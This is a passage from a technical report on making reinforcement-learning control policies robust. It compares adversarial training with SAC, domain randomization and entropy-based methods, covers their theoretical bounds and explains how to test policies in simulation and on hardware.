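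In a second simulated task, a quadrotor carried a load on a flexible cable. The test doubled the largest load, cable length and disturbance forces seen in training. Tracking error rose from 7.6 to 9.4 cm for RAPO, from 7.8 to 14.6 cm for domain randomization, and from 8.4 to 15.2 cm for RARL. RAPO had no crashes, while domain randomization crashed in 12% of episodes and RARL in 25%. The paper reports a sample of 20 episodes, but 12% of 20 is not a whole number, so the precision of these rates is unclear.

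### Choosing between a formula and an adversary

The choice of method often depends on what information is available. If the designer has recordings but no simulator, DR-SAC is the natural choice among these methods. If the designer has a simulator but cannot disturb it, SC-SAC requires the fewest changes to SAC. If the main uncertainty is one constant, such as the cart's mass, an adversary that chooses the parameter once per episode models the error more accurately than any of the formulas, which allow a new error at every step.

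| Method | Computation | Data | Simulator access | Errors covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-SAC | About 2 to 3 times SAC's training time | Fixed recordings with varied actions | None | Changed probabilities of outcomes that the generator produces |
| SC-SAC | Gradients of the critic with respect to the state | Same as SAC | Undisturbed runs | Small shifts of the next state |
| USR with SAC | Sampled next states and their gradients | Same as SAC | Undisturbed runs | Small shifts of the next state, larger in sensitive directions for Adv-USR |
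| RAPO | Steps in every simulator of the group, plus two searches | Fresh data for each PPO update | Adjustable parameters; steps from chosen states | Changed weights on the chosen parameter settings and on their next states |
| Trained adversary inside the simulator | A second policy, sometimes with its own critics | Disturbed runs | An input for the disturbance | Any error the disturbance channel can reproduce, including constant ones |

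## Why the policy can work outside its training conditions

The real machine will almost never be subject to the exact disturbances that the adversary applied in the simulator. There is a proof that the trained policy can still work, but the proof holds only if the real dynamics lie in the uncertainty set. The proof is also about the true worst-case return, which training does not measure.

### When the set contains the real dynamics

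The worst-case return is a minimum over all the dynamics in the set, so no member of the set can give a lower return:

$$R(\pi,P_{\text{real}})\;\ge\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)\qquad\text{if }P_{\text{real}}\in\mathcal P$$

Suppose the adversary can choose any floor friction between 0.4 and 0.8, and the policy's lowest expected return over this range is 2,000, at 0.47. The expected return on a real floor with a friction of 0.613 is then at least 2,000, even if no training episode used that value. The policy does not have to recognize the floor or adapt to it.

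The guarantee is for the expected return, so a single run can still end badly. It also assumes that the reward, the starting states and the sensor readings are as modelled. It covers a floor that becomes wet halfway through an episode only if the adversary is allowed to change the friction mid-episode.

The designer must also consider the worst case of the policy that will be deployed. SAC trains a stochastic policy, but engineers often deploy a deterministic version that always takes the most likely action, and this version has its own worst-case return. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) point out in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that many papers on maximum entropy methods such as SAC evaluate the deterministic version.

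### What the return against an adversary measures

Every permitted adversary $\nu$ produces one member of the set, $P_\nu$, so

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)\;\le\;R(\pi,P_\nu)$$

The return against a trained adversary is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case return. The return on the real machine can be higher or lower than this bound. In the friction example, the adversary might settle at a friction of 0.75, and the training log would show a return of 2,600. A real floor with a friction of 0.5 might give only 2,100, which is still above the lower bound of 2,000 from the containment argument.

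A better search can lower the upper bound, but a worse disturbance may exist even if the search doesn't find one. The measured return also has sampling error because it is an average over a limited number of episodes.

### Errors that nobody listed

Pinto and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every parameter that might differ between a simulator and the real world. A set defined by forces avoids the need for such a list because it covers errors by their effects, whatever their causes.

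Suppose a 10 kg block slides across a floor, and its friction coefficient is 0.6 in the simulator but 0.4 in reality. The friction force is then about 59 N in the simulator and 39 N in reality, so a 20 N push in the direction of motion makes the simulated block move like the real one. An adversary with a 20 N limit can supply this push. It can also reproduce a 15 N wind, a cable that drags with 10 N, or a 10-degree slope that pulls the block with about 17 N, even if the designer didn't anticipate them.

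Pinto and colleagues' adversary for the one-legged Hopper found a disturbance of this kind. The adversary could push only on the foot, but it learned to counteract gravity and reduce friction while the foot was on the ground.

Whether the set covers an error still depends on the size of the force. If a robot lands hard and presses its foot down with three times the weight of a 10 kg mass, the same error in the friction coefficient changes the friction force by 59 N, which exceeds the 20 N limit. The real dynamics are then inside the set during gentle contact but outside it at each landing. Errors can also add up to more than the limit, as with the slippery floor and the slope, which together require about 37 N.

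### Real dynamics outside the set

If the real dynamics are outside the set, the designer can ask how far they are from the nearest member. A standard result, the simulation lemma, limits how much the return of a fixed policy can change between two models. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. If the models have the same rewards and their next-state distributions differ by a total variation distance of at most $\epsilon$ in every state, then

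$$|R(\pi,P)-R(\pi,P')|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound allows a loss of 99 out of a maximum return of 100, so it rules out almost nothing. The bound is this loose because the horizon is long. With $\gamma=0.9$, the same $\epsilon$ allows a loss of only 0.9 out of 10. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

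Part of the loss is an artefact of the usual proof, which adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step. After 200 steps it has misplaced 200%, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two state distributions still overlap, which is at least $0.99^t$ after $t$ steps. This gives

$$|R(\pi,P)-R(\pi,P')|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$$

The allowed loss falls to about 49.7, and no general bound based on the same information can be lower. Lobel and Parr show this with two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives no reward. The process stays in the rewarding state forever in the first model, but in the second it has a 1% chance per step of moving to the other state permanently. A walking robot would lose half its return in the same way if it had a 1% chance per step of falling and being unable to get up.

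Total variation distance is also a poor measure of error for physical systems. In a deterministic simulator, two next states that differ by a thousandth of a millimetre have a total variation distance of 1, the largest possible value. Even the tight bound then allows a loss of 99, whether the simulator has a slightly wrong mass or models a completely different machine.

A useful lower bound on the return outside the training set requires an assumption about how smoothly the return varies with the dynamics. Suppose the return changes by at most 5,000 per unit of friction. If the policy earns at least 2,000 at a friction of 0.4, the edge of the set, it earns at least 1,750 at 0.35. But nobody knows the maximum rate of change in advance, and the return can change very sharply where a robot starts to fall. CoDRA's double pendulum, for example, fell far more often at a force just beyond its training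 limit than at one just within it.

Any benefit outside the set therefore has to be established by experiment. When Stanton and colleagues varied mass and friction, they found a gain on some robots but not on others, and none of these bounds predicts which robots will benefit.

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, give some evidence that practice on hard cases helps beyond the training range. In one task, a simulated arm pushes a puck to a target. The task is harder when friction and damping are low, because the puck keeps sliding after contact. Only a quarter of the training settings were like this. Their method looks for settings where the policy behaves differently than it does in a reference simulator, and trains more on those. It concentrated on the hardest part of the training range. The tests extended to harder settings than any used in training, and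 the method did better than uniform randomization in all but one test region, probably because the hardest cases inside the training range resemble those just outside it. An adversary also concentrates on hard cases, but it selects those where the policy's return is low.

### Robustness from entropy alone

SAC may be somewhat robust even without an adversary. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that maximizing reward plus entropy also maximizes a lower bound on a worst-case return. They assume positive rewards, undiscounted episodes of $T$ steps, next-state distributions with finite entropy, and a temperature fixed at 1.

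The theorem does not apply to the reward $r$ directly. To be robust for $r$, the learner has to train on an altered reward:

$$\bar r(s,a)=\frac1T\log r(s,a)+\mathcal H[s'\,|\,s,a]$$

The logarithm makes the learner cautious because it penalizes very low rewards more than it favours high ones. The entropy term favours states where the next state is already unpredictable, which should make the policy harder to exploit. If the noise is the same everywhere, this term is constant and can be dropped. Otherwise, the designer needs a model of the dynamics to compute it.

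The robust set contains the dynamics $\tilde p$ that satisfy

$$\mathbb E_{\pi,p}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\iint\frac{p(s'|s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s'|s_t,a)}\,da\,ds'\right]\le\epsilon$$

where $p$ is the nominal model. The ratio is large when $\tilde p$ makes an outcome rare that is common in training. The limit applies to the average over whole episodes, so the adversary can spend most of its budget $\epsilon$ in a few important states.

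The proof rewrites the return under $\tilde p$ as an average over nominal episodes, weighted by $\tilde p/p$. Taking logarithms turns each weight into an amount subtracted from the reward, so a change in the dynamics acts like a lower reward. The harm that the adversary can do for a given budget then depends on the entropy of the policy and of the dynamics. If $J(\pi;p,\bar r)$ is the reward-plus-entropy objective under the nominal model, the result is

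$$\min_{\tilde p}\;\mathbb E_{\pi,\tilde p}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right]\;\ge\;\exp\left(J(\pi;p,\bar r)+\log T-\epsilon\right)$$

The published theorem leaves out the $-\epsilon$ that the derivation requires. Consider a task with one state, two equally good actions and a reward of 1 for each of ten steps. The return is always 10, but without $-\epsilon$ the formula gives a lower bound of 10,240 for a policy that picks actions at random. With $\epsilon$ set to $10\ln2$, the smallest budget that admits the nominal model, the bound is exactly 10. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) subtract the budget in their bounds and remark that earlier formulations neglected either the budget or the temperature.

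### How far the theorem reaches

Ordinary SAC trains on $r$, not $\bar r$. If the noise is constant, its guarantee applies to a different reward, proportional to $\exp(T\,r)$. In an episode of 1,000 steps, an action whose original reward is 0.01 higher would earn about 22,000 times as much under this other reward. The resulting return is far from the one a designer usually wants to protect.

The finite-entropy assumption also excludes deterministic simulators with continuous states, including the standard physics simulators used in most tests in this field. Eysenbach and Levine calculate that, with Gaussian noise, an adversary can shift the next state by an amount that grows with its budget, but only if it also increases the noise, in their example from a standard deviation of 1 to $\sqrt2$. A shift with unchanged noise would exceed any finite budget. The set therefore excludes simple errors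 such as a wrong mass with unchanged noise. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that maximum entropy methods may not be robust over more conventional sets, such as those based on KL divergence.

Ashlag and colleagues prove more generally that no entropy bonus can turn the ordinary return into the exact worst-case return over a set of dynamics for every reward. When the reward is zero, the worst-case return is zero whatever the dynamics, but the bonus generally is not. An entropy bonus can still give a lower bound on the worst-case return.

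The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Eysenbach and Levine compared SAC with standard reinforcement learning on several simulated tasks:

- A robot arm pushed a puck to a goal, and an obstacle appeared only in the test. SAC's policy often went around it, while the standard policy almost always hit it.
- In the same task, the test moved the puck to one side after 20 steps. Only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient (the temperature) coped with the larger displacements.
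- An arm inserted a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the most harmful displacement of the hole. Both policies succeeded nearly always when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm only SAC's still worked, and beyond that neither did.

Eysenbach and Levine also compared SAC with Tessler and colleagues' two action-adversary methods on tasks with changed masses. With a high temperature, SAC did about as well as both or better. The adversary methods use the older DDPG algorithm, so Eysenbach and Levine also tried them with larger networks, a second critic or more exploration. These changes made little difference, except that the probabilistic-action adversary with larger networks did best on Hopper at high masses. None of the versions combined SAC with an adversary, so the comparison does not show what an adversary would add to SAC.

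### What an adversary adds to SAC

SAC draws new action noise at every step, so the noise mostly cancels over time, like the random gusts described earlier. An adversary can expose the learner to a push in the same direction for a whole episode, like that of a steady wind or a constant slope.

Action noise also tends to keep the policy near one route. Ashlag and colleagues trained a robot arm on a manipulation task, then placed an obstacle on its best route. They illustrate how a policy trained with an action-entropy bonus can fail badly in this test, while one trained with a bonus for visiting varied states often moved the arm around the obstacle. This differs from Eysenbach and Levine's result with the puck, so the benefit of action entropy probably depends on the obstacle's size and position. An adversary that could block the route during training would address the problem directly.

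The adversary also lets the designer choose the uncertainty set and keep the original reward. With entropy alone, the temperature determines the set, and it is unclear whether a higher temperature enlarges or shrinks it. Eysenbach and Levine argue that more entropy allows larger changes in the dynamics, but they find that a higher temperature shrinks the set for changes in the reward.

Several of the adversarial methods and formulas described earlier did better than SAC under changed dynamics, which suggests that they add some robustness. But Eysenbach and Levine found SAC robust only at relatively high temperatures, and Stanton and colleagues, for example, kept its temperature at 0.2. Part of an adversary's apparent advantage might disappear if SAC were run at a higher temperature.

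### Worst case or average

As the two gaits on dry and wet floors showed, domain randomization and the worst-case objective can prefer different policies. Which preference suits the designer depends partly on how common the harsh condition is. Suppose a delivery robot usually carries a light load and sometimes a heavy one:

| Policy | Return with light load | Return with heavy load | Average if 5% are heavy | Average if 50% are heavy | Worst case |
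|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gait | 100 | 10 | 95.5 | 55 | 10 |
| Careful gait | 80 | 70 | 79.5 | 75 | 70 |

Optimizing for the worst case always leads to the careful gait, while optimizing for the average leads to the fast gait as long as fewer than 25% of loads are heavy. If a designer knows that 5% are heavy and a failed delivery only causes a delay, the fast gait is the better choice. If a failure could injure someone and the return does not fully reflect this, the average is misleading.

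The average also depends on the sampling distribution, which designers often choose for convenience. If the designer samples light and heavy loads equally often because the true shares are unknown, domain randomization also yields the careful gait. Pinto and colleagues instead aim to maximize the conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. When 5% of loads are heavy, the worst tenth of deliveries averages 55 for the fast gait and 75 for the careful one, so the careful gait is better by this measure.

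Pinto and colleagues set a force limit instead of a percentile, and they liken a stronger adversary to a lower percentile. This is only an analogy, because a force limit does not specify how likely each condition is.

The worst-case objective has the opposite weakness, since a single extreme condition can determine the choice. Suppose the designer adds an overload condition in which the fast gait earns 6 points and the careful gait earns 5. The fast gait now scores one point higher under the worst-case objective, although the careful gait earns 60 points more with a heavy load.

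For linear systems with quadratic costs, the trade-off also depends on the amount of data. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, estimate a system's parameters from $N$ experiments and build a confidence region around the estimate. Over this region, their robust controller minimizes the largest gap between its cost and the best achievable cost, while domain randomization minimizes the average cost.

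With enough data, domain randomization's excess cost shrinks at the best possible rate. The bound for robust control also shrinks as $1/N$, but with a larger constant. Roughly, the domain randomization bound is the sum of all the parameters' contributions, while the robust control bound is the largest contribution multiplied by the number of parameters. For contributions of 10, 1 and 1, the first is 12 and the second is 30. With little data, robust control does better because it can stabilize the system from a coarse estimate. Fujinami and colleagues' experiments suggest that robust control is less efficient, but they have not proved that it must be.

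These results may not carry over to walking robots. In the linear problem, an unstable system has infinite cost, so one controller must stabilize almost every sampled system for the average to be finite. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) assumes such a controller exists. In a typical walking task, a fall lowers the return by only a limited amount, so the policy with the best average return may still fall in a small share of conditions.

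Mehta and colleagues observed something similar in a simulated lunar landing task, where weak engines make landing harder. Policies trained on engine strengths sampled uniformly from 8 to 20 failed at the weak end. Training only on strengths from 8 to 11 gave better results across the whole range, including strengths never used in training.

Domain randomization is simpler to run because it needs no second agent and no search for a minimum. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) calls it practical even for complex nonlinear systems, where worst-case methods might not scale well. But it prepares the policy only for variations the designer includes, as Kuang and colleagues showed in a comparison that randomized the wrong parameter. The worst-case objective is the better choice when failure is costly, the probabilities of the variations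 are unknown and the designer can justify the limits of the set. If the probabilities are known and occasional failures are acceptable, domain randomization's average objective makes better use of that knowledge.

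## Testing the policy before deployment

The return logged during adversarial training depends on one adversary and one disturbance channel, so it is a poor guide to performance on a real machine. A designer can learn more by freezing the policy and measuring its return on the nominal model, then varying one parameter at a time, then several together over a grid, then testing it in conditions beyond the training bound, against a new adversary, and finally on the hardware.

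A designer comparing training methods needs several training seeds per method, because one lucky run can reverse the ranking. Approving a particular network for deployment requires many test episodes with that network. If it scored best of five seeds on the test, its score is partly luck, so the designer needs to test it again with new random draws.

### Baselines

The adversarially trained policy should be compared with three baselines. Plain SAC measures how robust a policy is without disturbances in training. SAC trained with random noise of the same size, applied through the same channel as the adversary's disturbances, shows whether searching for harmful disturbances adds anything. Domain randomization shows whether optimizing average performance over the same conditions would work as well. Each baseline needs as much tuning as the adversarial method, and plain SAC should be run at several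 temperatures because Eysenbach and Levine found it robust only at fairly high ones.

A fair random baseline should include pushes that are as large as the adversary's and can last as long, because pushes redrawn at every step mostly cancel out.

Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, matched both properties. They trained a controller to keep a small aircraft on a path, using PPO rather than SAC, and tested it only in simulation. The adversary changed six aerodynamic coefficients, with limits on the size and speed of the changes taken from flight data. The baseline used random changes with the same limits. They trained four policies per setting and ran each for 1,000 trials:

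| Training disturbance | Training iterations | Average path error | Average of each trial's largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

After 100 iterations, the policies trained with random changes performed better than the adversarial ones. After 500, all four adversarial policies had a lower average largest error than any of the eight trained with random changes. The adversarial runs used about twice as many simulator steps per iteration, because the adversary collected its own data. But the policies trained with random changes did not improve between 100 and 500 iterations, so more data alone would probably not have closed the gap.

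The policies had not finished learning at 500 iterations. Another adversarial policy, trained for 1,000 iterations, had an average error of 2.77 m under adversarial changes. The paper gives no result for random training of the same length, so the size of the advantage after full training is unknown.

### Nominal return and sweeps of one parameter

The nominal test runs the policy in the simulator without disturbances. The designer should test the version that will be deployed, which for SAC is often the deterministic one. The difference between its return and that of plain SAC is the nominal performance given up for robustness. Because the test includes no model error, a policy that is fragile to such error can still score highest.

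A sweep changes one parameter and measures the return at each value without retraining. Here are invented results for two policies at four masses, relative to the nominal mass:

| Policy | Mass 0.5 | Mass 1 | Mass 1.5 | Mass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 3,500 | 1,500 | 300 |
| B | 2,600 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 1,600 |

Policy B gives up 500 at the nominal mass and gains 1,300 at double the mass. A common summary is the area under the curve, which joins the points with straight lines and measures the area below them. With points 0.5 apart, the areas are

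$$A:\;0.5\left(\tfrac{3000}{2}+3500+1500+\tfrac{300}{2}\right)=3325$$

$$B:\;0.5\left(\tfrac{2600}{2}+3000+2500+\tfrac{1600}{2}\right)=3800$$

Policy B wins by this measure, but other ranges and metrics give different verdicts:

| Metric | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area, mass 0.5 to 1 | 1,625 | 1,400 | A |
| Area, mass 0.5 to 1.5 | 2,875 | 2,775 | A |
| Area, mass 0.5 to 2 | 3,325 | 3,800 | B |
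| Worst case, mass 0.5 to 1 | 3,000 | 2,600 | A |
| Worst case, mass 0.5 to 1.5 | 1,500 | 2,500 | B |
| Worst case, mass 0.5 to 2 | 300 | 1,600 | B |
| Masses with a return of at least 2,800 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | A |
| Masses with a return of at least 2,500 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | B |
| Share of nominal return kept at double mass | 9% | 53% | B |

If the range ends at 1.5, A has the larger area and B has the better worst case. Plotting mass on a logarithmic scale, where halving and doubling are equal distances, also shrinks B's lead in area over the full range from 14% to 3%. The share of nominal return kept can be misleading too, since a policy that scores 500 at every mass keeps 100%.

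The designer should choose the test range, metric and pass mark before seeing the results, and base the range on the real machine. By linear interpolation between the test points, policy A is better at every mass up to about 1.17 times nominal. A is therefore the right choice if the robot never carries more than a tenth of its own weight, but only policy B is usable if the load can double the robot's mass.

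An average return can also hide failures. B's average return of 1,600 at double mass could mean that every episode scores about 1,600, or that half score 3,200 and the rest end in an immediate fall. The designer should count failed episodes separately, which takes more episodes than estimating an average. A policy that fails 2% of the time has a 67% chance of completing 20 episodes without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2%, the policy has to complete about 150 episodes without failing.

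A sweep doesn't test the values between its points, and the worst value may be one of them. This happened with the running robot, which sometimes performed worst at a friction near 0.5 in a range from 0.1 to 4.0.

### Grids of several parameters

Single-parameter sweeps can also miss harmful combinations. Suppose the cart from the earlier example is moving at 2 m/s when it starts to brake, 0.52 m from the end of its track. At full braking force, it stops in 0.50 m with the heaviest load and in 0.44 m with a motor 10% too weak, so it passes both sweeps. With the heavy load and the weak motor together, it needs 0.56 m and hits the end.

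A grid can test such combinations, but it grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten values for each of two parameters make 100 conditions, and ten for each of five make 100,000. With many parameters, the designer can instead test every combination of extreme values (32 for five parameters) and add random combinations from the interior. If the policy fails in 1% of the range, 300 random combinations have about a 95% chance of including at least one failing condition, but they could still miss a much smaller failure region.

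Zhai, Luo and colleagues, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022), used a grid to test a method called DICARL. It trains the learner and a force adversary with PPO in the main experiments, and an appendix covers a SAC version. DICARL adds a constraint from H-infinity control:

$$\mathbb E[F(s')]-F(s)\le\tfrac12\left(\lambda^2\|u\|-\|r\|\right)$$

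The learned function $F$ represents stored energy, and $\lambda$ sets how much effect a disturbance $u$ may have. In control theory, $r$ measures error, so the stored energy may rise only if the disturbance is large enough relative to the error. Both agents are penalized for breaking the constraint, which discourages the adversary from simply destabilizing the system.

The theory requires $F$ never to be negative, but the program fits $F$ to advantage estimates, which are often negative because they measure how much better an action is than the policy's average. The stability proof therefore does not cover the trained policy.

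Zhai and colleagues changed the masses of two body parts independently, from 0.1 to 1.9 times normal, which gave 100 combinations. They ran 700 episodes per combination, using policies from seven seeds, and counted the combinations with a failure rate below 2%:

| Method | Pendulum | Double pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
| RARL | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
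| Noisy-action adversary | 71.2 | 26.9 | 46.8 | 12.9 |
| Domain randomization | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |
| DICARL | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

Domain randomization had an advantage because it trained on the same range of masses used in the test, but DICARL passed more combinations on three of the four tasks. On the double pendulum, domain randomization did worse than plain PPO, possibly because some random masses make the pendulum top-heavy and very hard to balance. In a separate test with stronger adversaries, RARL's results on both pendulums fell sharply once the permitted force was large enough, while DICARL tolerated stronger forces.

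An episode counted as a success if it lasted longer than a set number of steps. This is a sensible test for a balancing task, but a hopping robot could pass it by standing still. A grid should therefore record the return as well as the failures.

### Conditions beyond the training bound

The designer should continue the sweeps past the limit used in training until the policy fails. This shows how much margin the policy has if the estimated limit is too small, and whether the return drops gradually or suddenly. In CoDRA's force sweeps, for instance, falls increased sharply just past the training limit.

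*Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* includes a simulated test of this kind. The learner, trained with SAC, controls a robot claw that has to turn an object by 180 degrees. The adversary adds a disturbance to each joint command:

$$\tilde a=a+\rho\,\bar a$$

Both $a$ and $\bar a$ lie between −1 and 1 in every dimension. Training used $\rho=0.6$, and the test varied $\rho$ from 0 to 1.4. For $\rho$ between 0.2 and 0.6, the adversarially trained policy kept a high reward while plain SAC failed. Above 0.8, both failed against the adversary. Under random noise, the adversarially trained policy kept its advantage over a much wider range of $\rho$.

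The margin therefore depends on the type of disturbance. A policy that tolerates random joint noise well past the training limit may have almost no margin against a coordinated disturbance. Similarly, a margin for errors in mass does not imply a margin for errors in friction or delay.

### A new adversary against the frozen policy

A sweep or grid tests only the conditions the designer chooses. To search for worse ones, the designer freezes the policy and trains a new adversary against it from scratch, as in the final tests of RACER and UACER. This adversary should use the same disturbance channel and limit as in training, so that the result applies to the chosen uncertainty set. Further runs can use other channels.

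Several adversaries are necessary because any one may settle on a weak disturbance. If three of them reduce the learner's return to 2,300, 1,900 and 1,400, the relevant result is 1,400, not the average. The designer should measure the return against that adversary again on fresh episodes, since the lowest of several noisy results tends to be too low. The new measurement is still only an upper bound on the worst-case return.

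A high return could also mean that the new adversaries are poor at finding weaknesses. This can be checked by training them against a plain SAC policy, which is known to be fragile. If they barely lower its return, they need more training or different settings. Every baseline needs its own new adversaries, trained for the same amount of time.

The adversary for the claw does not meet this standard. It trained alongside the robust policy and then attacked both that policy and plain SAC. Marquis and colleagues trained their test adversary against a separate, conventionally designed controller. This gives all their learned policies the same test, but it can miss a weakness that only one of them has.

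In some applications the designer can compute the worst case exactly. In *Real-Time Resilient Power System Operation with Defender-Attacker Soft Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Chan and colleagues (2026) train a defender that runs a power grid and an attacker that picks which components fail. They use a version of SAC in which the two agents learn at different speeds and the reward penalizes breaking the grid's operating limits. They tested it in simulation on two standard grid models, with 30 and 118 nodes and up to three simultaneous failures. They report less unserved demand and fewer limit violations than with conventional and other learning methods.

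Wei (2025) explains in *Resilient Power System Operation with Reinforcement Learning* that the attacker chooses from a finite list of failures. In a grid with 40 lines, three lines can fail in 9,880 ways. A designer could simulate all of them for a given level of demand and check whether the attacker had found the worst. With 200 lines there are about 1.3 million combinations, so a trained attacker becomes more useful.

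### The RobustRLlib benchmark

*RobustRLlib* (October 2026) applies one simulated test procedure to many algorithms. Earlier suites had a narrower scope. RWRL (2020) tested practical problems such as delay, RRLS (2024) concentrated on changed dynamics, and Robust-Gymnasium (2025) added more kinds of disturbance. *RobustRLlib* contains 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones. By its count, RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium each evaluated four robust algorithms.

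The benchmark defines 273 test conditions, which cover changes to the dynamics, observations, actions, rewards, timing and task. A change to the task might move the goal or blur the camera image. Disturbances can be random, chosen to oppose the policy, fixed, or variable over time, and several can act together. Most tests use policies from five training seeds, with 20 episodes per condition.

The main comparison covers 20 algorithms and 220 conditions, most of which change the dynamics. On the three locomotion tasks, the conditions change gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Returns are scaled so that reference scores for each task, such as those of a random and an expert policy, equal 0 and 100. The robust algorithms lead the standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 at the harshest, and both groups score lower as the changes grow.

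The table gives the average gains in points, with 95% intervals for the comparison between each method and its own base algorithm. Only methods with a matching base algorithm enter that comparison. "Offline" methods learn from recorded data:

| Group | Methods | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over all standard algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning method | ATLA, ATLA-SA, RSC | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
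| Online, disturbed simulator | RARL, domain randomization | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning method | RFQI, RORL, ATLA | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, altered data | RSC, RAMBO | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, generated future states | ROMB, FWM, PLR-PVL | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

The last row shows why each method needs its own baseline. The three methods in that row beat the standard algorithms by 9.8 points on average, but most of that gain comes from IQL, the base algorithm they share. Their gain over IQL is 2.5 points, with an interval that includes zero.

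A smaller comparison on Hopper tests each kind of disturbance separately. Among online methods, SAC with domain randomization ranks first for changed dynamics and delayed actions. This combination is labeled DR-SAC in the benchmark but is unrelated to the KL-based method of the same name. ATLA-SA, which trains PPO against an adversary that falsifies observations, ranks first for disturbed observations and disturbed actions. The best offline method depends on the disturbance.

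*RobustRLlib* concludes that methods do not reliably perform best on the type of error they were designed for. RARL, for example, targets changed dynamics but is not the best method for handling them. This weakens a common assumption in the field, but it does not overturn published results, because the benchmark uses its own tasks and settings.

Some of those settings affect the rankings. On the locomotion tasks, domain randomization trained with changes of up to 10% in gravity, body shape and motor strength, the same three parameters that the main comparison varies. RARL trained with pushes of up to 5 N instead. ATLA-SA had about 5 million training steps, compared with 2 million for PPO and 1 million for SAC, and its policy has a memory of 100 steps. Its lead may therefore come partly from longer training or from memory.

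The benchmark also does not test the method this report describes, SAC trained against an adversary in a simulator, because its version of RARL uses PPO or TRPO. The closest method is RAMBO, which trains SAC on recorded data and on a learned dynamics model that it adjusts to lower the policy's value. The benchmark does not train a new force adversary against each frozen policy either. Its SAC results are still a useful guide to the base algorithm. Methods that reuse old data, like SAC, generally scored higher on locomotion, while methods that need fresh data did better on a maze and a driving task.

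Combined disturbances were much harder than single ones. *RobustRLlib* tested ATLA-SA and RORL, the strongest online and offline methods, on Hopper with changed friction, masses and motor strength, combined with occasional pushes, noisy motors and delayed actions. Both scored less than half their nominal result. The 8 to 16 millisecond delay alone reduced the score by about two-thirds. A designer who varies only physical parameters would miss this weakness.

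In another part of the benchmark, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer without straining its joints. SPiDR, a method designed for safety, and PPO with domain randomization each succeeded in 99.6% of episodes. SPiDR stayed within the joint strain limit in 84% of episodes, while PPO with domain randomization exceeded it in every episode. If a machine can damage itself while completing its task, the test should measure that separately from task success.

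### Hardware

A hardware test can reveal errors that nobody put into the simulator, but it covers few conditions. Even after ten successes in a row, the failure rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The harshest disturbances may also be too dangerous to try. The designer can start at low speed with the machine restrained, record the actual delays and motor errors, and check whether they lie inside the uncertainty set. If they don't, the simulated tests need wider ranges before the hardware test continues.

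The designer should include the baselines in this test too. Batteries run down and joints wear, so the designer should alternate between policies instead of finishing all of one policy's trials before starting the next.

In the claw study, the policies went straight from the simulator to a real robot without further training. The paper gives these success rates, each from 50 runs:

| Disturbance | Training | No disturbance | Size 0.5 | Size 0.8 | Size 1.0 |
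|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | SAC with adversary | 100% | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| Random | Plain SAC | 100% | 88% | 82% | 38% |
| Adversary | SAC with adversary | 100% | 86% | 4% | 2% |
| Adversary | Plain SAC | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

At size 0.8 against the adversary, the adversarially trained policy had a success rate of 4% and the plain SAC policy 0%. These rates understate the difference, because the adversarially trained policy could still turn the object by about 120 degrees, while the plain SAC policy could hardly move it. A measure of partial progress would have shown this.

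This is direct evidence that SAC trained against an adversary can be more robust than plain SAC on a physical robot. It covers one task and one kind of disturbance, which the experimenters added to the commands in software. The study did not compare against SAC trained with random noise or domain randomization, so its results do not show whether the improvement came from the adversary specifically or from training with disturbances of any kind.

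Zhai and colleagues also tested DICARL on hardware, with PPO as the learning algorithm. They trained a controller for a quadrotor's rotation in simulation and installed it on a real quadrotor without further optimization. The quadrotor flew through two racing gates with no load and with loads of 63 g and 99 g. Compared with a conventional PID controller, DICARL had a lower average error in pitch (0.22 against 0.36) and roll (0.12 against 0.32), but a higher error in yaw (0.07 against 0.05).

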